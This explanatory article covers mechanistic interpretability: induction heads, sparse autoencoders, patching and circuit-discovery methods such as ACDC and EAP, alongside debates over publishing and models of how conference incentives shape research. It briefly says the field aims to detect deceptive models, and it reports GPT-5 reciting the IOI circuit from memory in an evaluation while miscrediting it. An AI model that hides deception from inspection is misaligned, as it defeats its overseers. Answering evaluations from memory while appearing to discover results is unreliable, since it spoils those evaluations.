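# Academic publication incentives and their effect on mechanistic interpretability research

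## What is mechanistic interpretability, and how did it enter academic publishing?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down the procedure it ends up following. Researchers try to recover that procedure from the trained network. Some do this out of scientific curiosity, and many hope to catch dangerous behaviour, such as deception, that tests of a model's outputs might miss.

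In the field's first years, most researchers posted their results on blogs and forums. In 2023 they began submitting many more papers to the large machine-learning conferences, where an acceptance counts towards a degree, a job or a grant. Some researchers complain that conferences reward new techniques and benchmark scores over patient study of how particular models work. Others credit academic habits with bringing in controls and comparisons that the blog posts often lacked.

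### How a model completes "ABABA"

Most of the field's vocabulary can be explained with one small example from *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the field. The example is about how a language model, given the text "ABABA", predicts "B" as the next letter.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises it layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these revisions are made by attention heads and by blocks called MLPs. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the list instead of overwriting it, so a researcher can treat the list as a sum of contributions from identifiable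 parts.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a pair of attention heads that continues the sequence "A B A B A" with "B". The earlier head copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so the second and fourth positions, which hold B, also carry the information "preceded by A". The current token, at the fifth position, is A. The later head, called the induction head, therefore puts most of its attention on the second and fourth positions and copies B forward, which makes B the more likely output. A model with a single layer cannot have an induction head, because the induction head needs the earlier head's output. The rule holds whatever A and B are, so it is a small algorithm and not a memorised table of letter pairs.

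"Preceded by A" is an example of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires a feature both to predict that the property is present and to affect what the model does, which is a fairly demanding standard. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a particular behaviour.

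Finding features would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing. Usually it doesn't. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and the leading explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models pack in more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the field's best-known attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation vector x as

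x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

with nearly all the coefficients f at zero. With luck, one dictionary entry switches on exactly where the previous token was A. The rewriting loses information, though. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

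Researchers who already have a property in mind can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. To probe for "preceded by A", they would collect activations from many texts, label each position yes or no, and fit the classifier. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

To find out which components cause a prediction, researchers need to intervene on the model. One method, activation patching, replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, a model predicts C after "ACACA" and B after "ABABA". A researcher can save the induction head's output at the last position of the first text and insert it at the same position in the second. If the prediction moves from B to C, that head carries the answer. Patching the earlier head should change little, even though the circuit depends on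 it, because it marks the same positions as "preceded by A" in both texts. Patching reveals only what differs between the two inputs. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, swapping activations between a sentence about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy can locate what separates Paris from Rome, but not what makes the model name a city. Researchers can detect the earlier head's role by deleting its output altogether, which is called ablation.

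Steering also intervenes on the model: the researcher adds a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. For example, adding the "preceded by A" direction at a position that holds D should draw the induction head's attention there and push the prediction towards D. A better-known example is a direction that makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

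Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation a model actually performs. For induction heads, the evidence of faithfulness is stronger in some models than in others. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations to test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's improvement at predicting a text as it reads more of it. They found strong causal evidence in small models built only from attention heads, but acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output, and by that standard the "ABABA" explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern.

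### Two communities

University researchers in natural language processing were studying the internals of models well before the word "mechanistic" became common. Saphra and Wiegreffe date this community's focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to about 2016. These researchers trained probes for grammar, mapped attention patterns and identified individual neurons. Many struggled to find an audience until 2018, when the BlackboxNLP workshop began. It quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

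The other community began by studying vision models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles on the circuits inside these models. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classifier and were attracting growing criticism. The approach was new in computer vision. Members of the group then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where interpretability research already had a workshop, a literature and long-running debates. They published their work on the company's own Transformer Circuits Thread.

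According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers stood out more for their culture than their technique. Many came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding models might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Olsson and colleagues published the induction heads paper on Anthropic's site in March 2022 but did not post it to arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers look for new papers, until September. Academics often did not know this community existed, and its members could easily mistake the academics' silence for lack of interest.

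Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, because both were publishing in the older tradition by 2019. They assign papers to one camp or the other by the authors' backgrounds and networks, which leaves room for judgement.

Staying out of journals and conferences was partly habit, but some members of the safety community stayed out because they feared that understanding models better would help people build more powerful ones. The induction heads paper gave them a concrete case when the designers of H3, a new architecture that handles long texts with less computation than standard attention, drew on it. The team behind H3's successor, Hyena, also drew on the paper. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post on the episode, judges that the two architectures would probably not speed up AI much, but according to a comment under the post, alarm about H3 helped to prompt the main debate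 about this risk.

That debate took place under a post by Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it as an example of advocacy against publication, which is a little unfair, because Hobbhahn and Chan thought publishing was good by default. They thought it attracts more researchers, brings feedback and makes people check their findings. They wanted to restrict only work with a high potential to advance AI capabilities, by sharing it first with a small trusted circle.

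Some respondents went further. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that in an ideal world interpretability researchers would share freely among themselves and keep their results from everyone else. James Payor admired the transformer circuits work but thought publishing it had probably done harm. Others replied that spreading the results was clearly worth it because so few people worked on interpretability compared with the number building more capable systems. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the induction heads paper, thought that what researchers worked on mattered more than where they published. He wanted a field that valued scientific understanding, not one "where the goal is to make a number go up". He was referring to people who push model performance, but critics of benchmark-driven interpretability later raised a similar concern.

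### The dispute over rediscovery

When mechanistic interpretability researchers started publishing at conferences, they got a mixed reception. Academics complained on social media that the newcomers were presenting old ideas as discoveries. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling language models through their internal representations, but objected that it left out about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines (the standard methods a new one should be compared against). Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing.

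Some of these complaints are easy to verify, though the charge of rediscovery applies more to the field's methods than to its best findings. Nanda's popular guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Language researchers had published on sparse codes, the idea behind SAEs, since at least 2018, and had learned from experience that a probe needs controls. But Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies, which had described predictable attention heads individually without explaining how a pair of them interacts.

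*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that mechanistic researchers responded that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than the older methods had. It says the dispute eventually led both groups to re-examine their methods and borrow from each other. The groups remained somewhat separate, however. Mechanistic researchers set up their own workshops and sent most of their papers to general machine-learning conferences rather than to the ACL tracks, where reviewers were most likely to know the earlier work.

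The Anthropic team's best-known results became ordinary subjects of academic research. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studies questions the team had left open, such as why a model forms several induction heads and how they depend on one another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes the field as closely tied to Anthropic and the AI safety community, but says academic labs do a growing share of the work.

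### What an accepted paper is worth

In machine learning, the main conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) carry the prestige that journals have in most other sciences. Authors submit a full paper by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers, who do not see the authors' names, judge whether it is sound, original, significant and clear. The authors reply to the reviews, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs everything and recommends a decision. Very roughly, a quarter to a third of submissions are accepted. Researchers whose paper is rejected usually revise it and try the next conference a few months later.

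Formal publication matters a great deal to doctoral students. Many supervisors and departments expect a thesis to contain several papers of publishable quality, and employers who cannot judge the research themselves can still count acceptances. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that traditional academia usually does not count a blog post as research, however good it is.

The same rewards may at first have kept academics away from mechanistic interpretability. One commenter under their post reported that experienced academics found the field's aims too ambitious. Academics are judged by measures such as the h-index, which combines how many papers a researcher has written with how often those papers are cited, so it was safer to work on something more likely to succeed. Another commenter, who had students at the University of Melbourne, expected colleagues to take up interpretability if it looked interesting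 or "likely to be high status". These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that publication incentives affected who entered the field before they could affect what its researchers studied.

### How fast the field has grown

By 2025, mechanistic interpretability was no longer a risky choice of subject. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted 80,814 papers by topic from the main tracks of five conferences (ACL, ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR and the computer vision conference CVPR). The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose 3.7-fold in one year. The conferences were also growing quickly, so the last column, calculated from their totals, is the fairer measure.

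| Year | Mechanistic interpretability papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

One paper in two hundred is still not many, though the true number is probably higher. Khanbayov and Kurban used a program to pick the most representative phrases from each paper's title and any keywords its authors supplied, then merged close variants. A study of sparse autoencoders that doesn't use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in its title or keywords could easily be counted under another topic, and plain "interpretability" is a separate topic in their data. Wording also differs between conferences. The count leaves out workshops, where new subjects tend to appear first, as well as the ACL's secondary "Findings" papers and all of EMNLP, a major natural language processing conference that has hosted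 BlackboxNLP.

The jump from 27 papers to 100 may overstate the field's growth, since some of those papers may be older kinds of research under a newer name. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that established language researchers were adopting the word "mechanistic" for work they might once have called something else, because students and funders were interested in mechanistic research. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, had given millions of dollars in grants. Counting papers by label cannot show how much of the growth came from relabeling.

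## How could publication incentives change what researchers study?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found that 77% of 617 explainability papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 proposed a new method, although only about a fifth of the papers were on mechanistic interpretability. This doesn't show that conferences caused the focus on new methods, since a young field may need them and many researchers enjoy inventing them.

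Two well-developed explanations, both from outside machine learning, describe how rewarding accepted papers could change the projects researchers take on. In the first, from economics, researchers choose different projects in response to the rewards. In the second, from the study of scientific practice, the rewards determine who stays in the field and trains students, so the mix of projects can change even if no one responds to the rewards.

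### Rewarding the work that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how much work people do and which work they do.

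In the model, an employer wants two kinds of work from an employee but can measure only one. The employee enjoys working up to a point and would work that many hours for a fixed salary. Each hour beyond that is more unpleasant than the last, and both kinds of work are equally tiring. On a fixed salary, the employee has no reason to prefer either kind and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured work, the employee can earn more with no extra effort by moving hours to it, and so moves all of them.

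Suppose a doctoral student happily works 40 hours a week, half of them on a new technique and half on checking whether an earlier explanation of a model's behaviour is correct. If only the technique helps to get a paper accepted, the student gains by spending all 40 hours on it, and perhaps another five. The student then works more hours in total but no longer checks the explanation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worth nothing without the unmeasured work, the best contract contains no bonus. In their example, a client can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail.

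This result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same hours. In a more general version of the model they can also help each other, and the best bonus for the measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

scaled down to allow for noisy measurement. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder each kind of work becomes when the employee does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured work becomes harder as the employee does more of it. When C₁₂ is positive, the bonus drives out unmeasured work, so the best bonus is smaller and can even be negative. When C₁₂ is negative, doing one kind of work makes the other easier, and a larger bonus is justified.

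In interpretability, work on methods could either displace case studies or support them. A student who writes a method paper has less time for a case study that year, but a good method can make many later case studies easier. For example, researchers now routinely use activation patching to investigate particular mechanisms.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives. A research field could divide its work similarly. If university groups produced the methods while salaried company researchers did the long case studies, a conference full of method papers would be no cause for concern.

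The comparison with employment is fairly loose, since no single employer sets the terms of an academic career and conferences do accept some case studies. But reviewers can quickly see that a method is new or scores higher, while checking whether a claimed mechanism is correct may require repeating the experiments.

### Selection without dishonesty

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes how research methods that produce more papers spread over time, whether or not they are good methods. Groups that use them publish more and place more of their students in academic jobs, and the students take their supervisors' methods with them. This can happen without researchers responding to incentives, or even noticing them.

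They can be bad ones because positive results are easier to publish than negative results. Suppose that groups test claims such as "these attention heads carry out this behaviour" and publish only when the test supports the claim. Let b be the share of tested claims that are true, W the power of the test (the probability that it supports a true claim) and α its false-positive rate (the probability that it supports a false claim). Then

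share of positive results that are true = Wb / (Wb + α(1 − b))

If b = 0.1 and W = 0.8, then 10 of every 100 claims are true, and a group that tests all 100 will confirm 8 of the true ones on average. A careful group, with α = 0.05, will also wrongly confirm an average of 4.5 of the 90 false claims, so 64% of its 12.5 positive results are true. A loose group, with α = 0.2, will wrongly confirm 18, so only 31% of its 26 positive results are true. The loose group therefore has about twice as many positive results to publish from the same 100 claims.

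Smaldino and McElreath use these settings to compare careful and loose labs, and they also assume that careful work takes longer. In each round of their model, a careful lab has a 62.5% chance of starting a new study, and a loose lab has a 76.5% chance. Excluding replications, their figures give the following averages over 100 rounds.

| | Claims tested | Positive results | True | False | Share true |
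|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 62.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 64% |
| Loose lab | 76.5 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 31% |

The loose lab publishes two and a half times as many papers and makes slightly more true discoveries, so its members could sincerely believe that their way of working is better for science. But it harms readers, who can't tell which six of its 20 papers are right.

Nobody has measured b, W or α for interpretability, so these percentages only illustrate the argument. But loose methods are easy to find. Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* and repeatedly found faithfulness scores or ablation effects offered as causal evidence without a statement of the assumptions this requires. A student could learn this habit from a supervisor in good faith.

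Smaldino and McElreath simulated how a community of 100 labs changes over many generations. Each lab has a level of effort e, between 1 and 100, which sets its false-positive rate at α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e), where W is power, fixed at 0.8. All the labs start at e = 75, which gives the careful lab's rate of 0.05. The loose lab's rate of 0.2 corresponds to e = 15. After every round, an old lab closes, and a lab with a strong publication record founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Over a million rounds, effort fell and false results became more common, although every lab was honest.

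Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not prevent it, even when half of all studies were replications. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replications were easy to publish, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times what it had gained from publishing the finding. With enough replication, careful labs do better on average than careless ones, but a few careless labs never get caught, and those have the best records of all. Their methods spread if the labs with the best records train most of the next generation.

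*The natural selection of good science* (2020), a reply, models labs that also copy successful competitors but use theory to choose which hypotheses to test. Under those conditions, competition to publish can produce good science. The formula suggests a reason. If theory raises b, the share of tested claims that are true, from 0.1 to 0.5, 100 claims give the careful group 42.5 positive results and the loose group 50, so carelessness gains much less than before. The results are also far more reliable, since 94% of the careful group's and 80% of the loose group's are true. Competition to publish is therefore more likely to harm interpretability if its researchers have little theory for judging which mechanisms are likely.

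For empirical evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated calls for larger studies. They consider the evidence persuasive but not conclusive. They also acknowledge that hiring committees often look at quality, which in some fields may offset the pressure to publish more papers.

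Interpretability has probably not had time for the whole process, since students who began submitting to conferences in 2023 have barely started to run groups of their own. Copying can be faster, because an established group can adopt a successful rival's methods within months.

Selection could affect topics as well as rigour. Smaldino and McElreath warn that if shallower work produces more papers, researchers who want to spend years on a difficult problem may end up without jobs. This part of their argument comes closest to the complaint that conferences discourage long case studies.

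### What researchers say about their own field

Some interpretability researchers report that publication incentives affect their field. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, write that a paper can be accepted for a new method without showing that the method is useful, while reviewers may dismiss work that does show a use as "merely engineering". In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, novelty is the measured work and usefulness is the unmeasured work. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge research by its actionability, meaning whether its findings support decisions outside interpretability.

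The 12 authors say that the rest of machine learning has the same problem, but a new method there usually has to beat older ones on an established benchmark, which gives some evidence that it works. Interpretability has few agreed tests, so a new method can be publishable without being better than older ones. The authors know the field well, but they do not compare acceptance rates for papers that introduce methods and papers that apply them.

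In a comment under his reading list for newcomers, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, Neel Nanda explained why he rarely found academic interpretability useful. He thought that reverse-engineering a model was hard to publish because it did not fit the usual benchmark framing and because the field had no agreed way to establish what was true. In his view, a good supervisor should probably discourage a student from such work, within reason, if it would be much harder to publish, because looking after the student's career is part of the job. Even academics who do not care about publications themselves often have students and collaborators who do.

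The comment is limited evidence because Nanda was reasoning about what a supervisor should do, not describing a case. He was also explaining why academics might avoid mechanistic interpretability altogether, at a time when researchers had submitted only a few mechanistic papers to ICLR. Supervisors who now steer students from case studies to method papers within the field would be doing something different. Nanda also said he was confused about the question and that simple chauvinism on his part was "a pretty coherent explanation" for his low opinion of academic work.

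Testimony from experienced researchers can show that they believe the pressure exists and how a reward might influence a particular decision, but not how often rewards have that effect or what the same people would have studied if papers had not mattered. A researcher may sincerely blame reviewers for a choice they would have made anyway. People who are content with conferences also have less reason to write about them.

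Publication incentives may even encourage complaints about interpretability research. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* is a position paper, meaning that it argues for a view instead of reporting new results, and the main conferences now have tracks for such papers. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used a language model to classify 191 submissions to those tracks. It labelled 74.9% as proposals to adjust or improve existing practice, and a human annotator agreed with 81% of its labels overall. Yang and colleagues suggest such papers help careers because reviewers can check a specific criticism but may see a proposal for a wholly new direction as speculation. They also found that papers tied more closely to measurements, datasets or experiments did not receive reliably higher scores. The critics of interpretability may be right,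 but the number of critical papers is weak evidence of how serious the problem is.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Reviewers respond to incentives too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews. In its model, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful reviews and quick ones that rely on superficial signs of quality. As more authors design their work for acceptance, reviewers have more work and more reason to review quickly. As quick reviews become more common, authors gain more from designing work for acceptance.

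Liu and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Producing an exploratory paper subtracts 0.2 from the author's expected value, and producing a paper designed for acceptance subtracts 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of papers designed for acceptance, while quick reviewers reverse those rates. If every review is careful, exploratory papers have the higher expected value, at 0.45 (0.65 − 0.2) compared with 0.35 (0.45 − 0.1). If more than a quarter of reviews are quick, papers designed for acceptance have the higher expected value. Reviewers, in turn, prefer quick reviews once more than half of the authors design their work for acceptance.

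The community nearly always ends up with either exploratory research and careful reviews or acceptance-oriented research and quick reviews, depending on where it starts. The acceptance rate is 65% in both cases, so the difference would not show up in publication figures. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted paper designed for acceptance has a value of 0.6, the average value per submission is 0.65 with careful reviews and 0.39 with quick ones. This loss depends entirely on the assumed values. If accepted papers designed for acceptance had a value of 1.2, the average would be higher with quick reviews, at 0.78.

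The model concerns the automation of research and reviewing, and none of its numbers come from interpretability. It still gives a reason to think that a field's history may matter. An interpretability reviewer who is short of time could look for a new technique and a table of scores without checking whether the explanation is right. If enough reviewers did this, authors would learn to supply techniques and tables, and a small reform might not change that. In the model's example, an outside body would have to arrange careful reviews for more than three quarters of submissions to guarantee recovery. A temporary reward for careful reviewing could also work if it lasted until enough authors and reviewers had changed their habits.

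### Other explanations for the same pattern

Researchers may have reasons other than publication incentives to favour new methods, benchmark scores and small models. They may lack the computing power or access to study larger models, choose problems they think they can solve, copy the leading laboratories, or follow their funders' interests. Any of these could produce many of the same papers, so distinguishing between the explanations requires cases where they predict different results.

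| Explanation | What it predicts | What publication incentives predict instead |
|---|---|---|
| Limited compute and model access | People with small budgets study small models even if they don't need papers, and academics move to larger models once they can get them. | People with equal resources choose different models depending on whether they need papers. |
| Tractability | Company and independent researchers choose the same kinds of problem as academics, and topics change when a new tool makes a question easier. | Given two equally manageable problems, people who need papers choose the one reviewers are more likely to reward. |
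| Imitation of leading laboratories | Academics take up whatever a leading laboratory releases, including long case studies, and lose interest when the laboratory moves on. | Academics copy the parts that make good conference papers and leave the rest. |
| Funders' tastes | Groups with different funders study different topics, and the topics change when grant programmes change. | Groups that need papers equally make similar choices whoever funds them. |

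The size of the models researchers study is an especially uncertain clue to the effect of publication incentives. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, and, as Orgad and colleagues point out, the companies with the most powerful models often keep these private. Outsiders can't study such models in detail, whatever reviewers want. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that machine-learning reviewers often treat scale and complexity as signs of depth. If interpretability reviewers do the same, publication incentives should push academics towards larger models, and the popularity of small ones would need another explanation. But publication deadlines could also push academics towards small models, which let a student finish more experiments in time.

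The effects of tractability and publication incentives are hard to separate because projects with quick, clear results appeal to curious researchers and are also easy to turn into papers. The most informative comparison is with researchers who have similar skills and equipment but don't need to publish. If they also avoid long case studies, the difficulty of the work is probably a large part of why researchers avoid them.

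Smaldino and McElreath expect researchers to imitate the methods of prestigious groups, but in their model groups succeed by publishing. Anthropic's interpretability team became influential through articles on its own website, without depending on conference acceptances. Its influence on academics is therefore evidence that imitation affects what researchers study separately from publication incentives.

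Funding overlaps with publication because papers can give an organisation legitimacy with grantmakers, as Hobbhahn and Chan noted in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. A grant is a publication incentive if it depends on a record of accepted papers, but not if it simply funds work on the funder's favourite topic, even if that work later appears at a conference. Comparing groups by funder is difficult because many researchers have several funders. Orgad and colleagues, for example, thank Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety research, as well as the US National Science Foundation, the US health research agency ARPA-H and others.

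The timing of a shift towards method papers would be weak evidence that publication incentives caused it. Mechanistic researchers began submitting to conferences in large numbers in 2023, so a shift after that date would fit the incentive account. But Anthropic also published an influential study using sparse autoencoders that year, and academics who were simply following Anthropic would have begun writing about the method at about the same time.

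## Have new methods displaced long studies of single mechanisms?

Research on circuits began with people tracing single mechanisms by hand, and within months some of the same people had written an algorithm to do part of the work. Many later papers improve on that algorithm. Publication incentives could explain this, but so could how slow it is to trace circuits by hand.

### A circuit traced by hand

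In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. It could do this by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model does something like this, and which of its 144 attention heads are involved.

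They worked backwards from the output. They measured the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one before it converts scores into probabilities. It averaged 3.56. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with what it produced on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. They made the replacement only along the direct route from that head to the model's output, a variant of activation patching that they called path patching. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was directly helping to produce the answer.

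The three heads that stood out, all in the last few layers, attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. Patching the routes into the name movers led to four earlier heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John". Patching the routes into those four led to heads that detect a repeated name, some of them induction heads. Together, these heads roughly carry out the crossing-out procedure.

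The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, some of them unexpected. Two heads make the right answer less likely. When the researchers deleted all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role.

On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. It did worse on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues deleted the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. For some sets of heads, found by deliberate search, the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. The researchers also could not explain why the four middle heads attend where they do, and they did not study the MLPs, although the model fails at the task without them. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, suggested more complicated behaviour.

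All five authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one also worked at the University of California, Berkeley. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2023 conference, so a long case study of one behaviour in one small model could pass peer review.

### From hand search to algorithm

One of the five, Arthur Conmy, later automated part of the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that the IOI study and several others had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, with example texts and a way to score it. They divide the model into components and the connections between them, then patch the connections repeatedly to find the ones that matter. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates only the patching.

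ACDC starts with the graph G of all the connections and moves from the output back towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a text that does not call for the behaviour. It then compares the predictions with those of the full model, using the KL divergence D, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC permanently deletes a connection when

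D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ

The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already traced. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this behaviour, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the connections covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On IOI, an eight-minute run on one graphics processor returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit.

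The missing heads included the two that make the right answer less likely. A much lower threshold recovered these two, along with many heads that the manual study had not documented. The results also depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues scored each method by how well it separated connections inside the manual IOI circuit from those outside, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC scored 0.87 and two older techniques scored 0.82 and 0.79. With logit difference, ACDC fell to 0.59 and one of the older techniques rose to 0.84. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the manual circuits were an unreliable standard for comparison, because the people who traced them had reported gaps in their own understanding.

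### Faster and more faithful

Six months after ACDC, Conmy published a faster method with Aaquib Syed and Can Rager, under the title "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery". ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects instead:

effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the original activation, a′ is the activation that would replace it, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a changes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this reduces the number of runs from one per connection to a small fixed number. The estimates are rough. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they explain only about 27% of the variation in the true patching effects on one task. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, because a circuit depends more on the ranking of the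 connections than on the exact size of each effect.

Researchers later developed methods to find more faithful circuits. A gradient can be close to zero even for an important component, so EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna and others introduced in 2024, combines gradients from several points between the two inputs. One version uses KL divergence as its score. *Beyond Patching* counts it as an advantage that this version optimises the same quantity researchers use to judge circuits, which is reasonable but makes a good result less informative. Another 2024 method, edge pruning, learns which connections to keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning matched the faithfulness of earlier circuits in GPT-2 with fewer than half the connections, and that it worked on a model with 13 billion parameters.

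Since then, progress on faithfulness has been less clear. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared EAP-IG with a newer variant, EAP-GP, on two tasks and two models, and EAP-IG performed better every time. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that another successor, CEAP, gave more consistent circuits but was not reliably more faithful. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library that collects the rival methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default. Papers still propose new methods, as *Beyond Patching* did in November 2026.

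IOI in GPT-2 small is still a standard test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). It may now be too familiar to be a good test of AI agents, since an agent that appears to discover the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 correctly describes the main parts of the circuit from memory, though it credits the work to Anthropic.

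None of these methods does everything that Wang and colleagues did. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, tools like ACDC identify which parts of a model matter for a task but do not explain what those parts do. Researchers still have to work that out through repeated guesses and custom experiments, most of which never appear in the published paper.

### The case for building tools

Automating the search made sense because even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections, and a person who has traced one behaviour by hand has to start again for the next. An automated method can be reused. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to look for the circuits behind a single concept, animacy, in four different models. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) used it to decide which parts of a model to edit when changing what the model knows. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms,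 work on methods here makes work on mechanisms easier.

Method builders also need hand-traced circuits to check their results against. Conmy and colleagues checked theirs against three circuits from language models and two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run known programs. If nobody traces new circuits, researchers will keep judging new methods by how well they recover the same few, which are not typical. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for researchers' choice of tasks that were easy to define and study, and they say attempts on arbitrary behaviours have gone less well.

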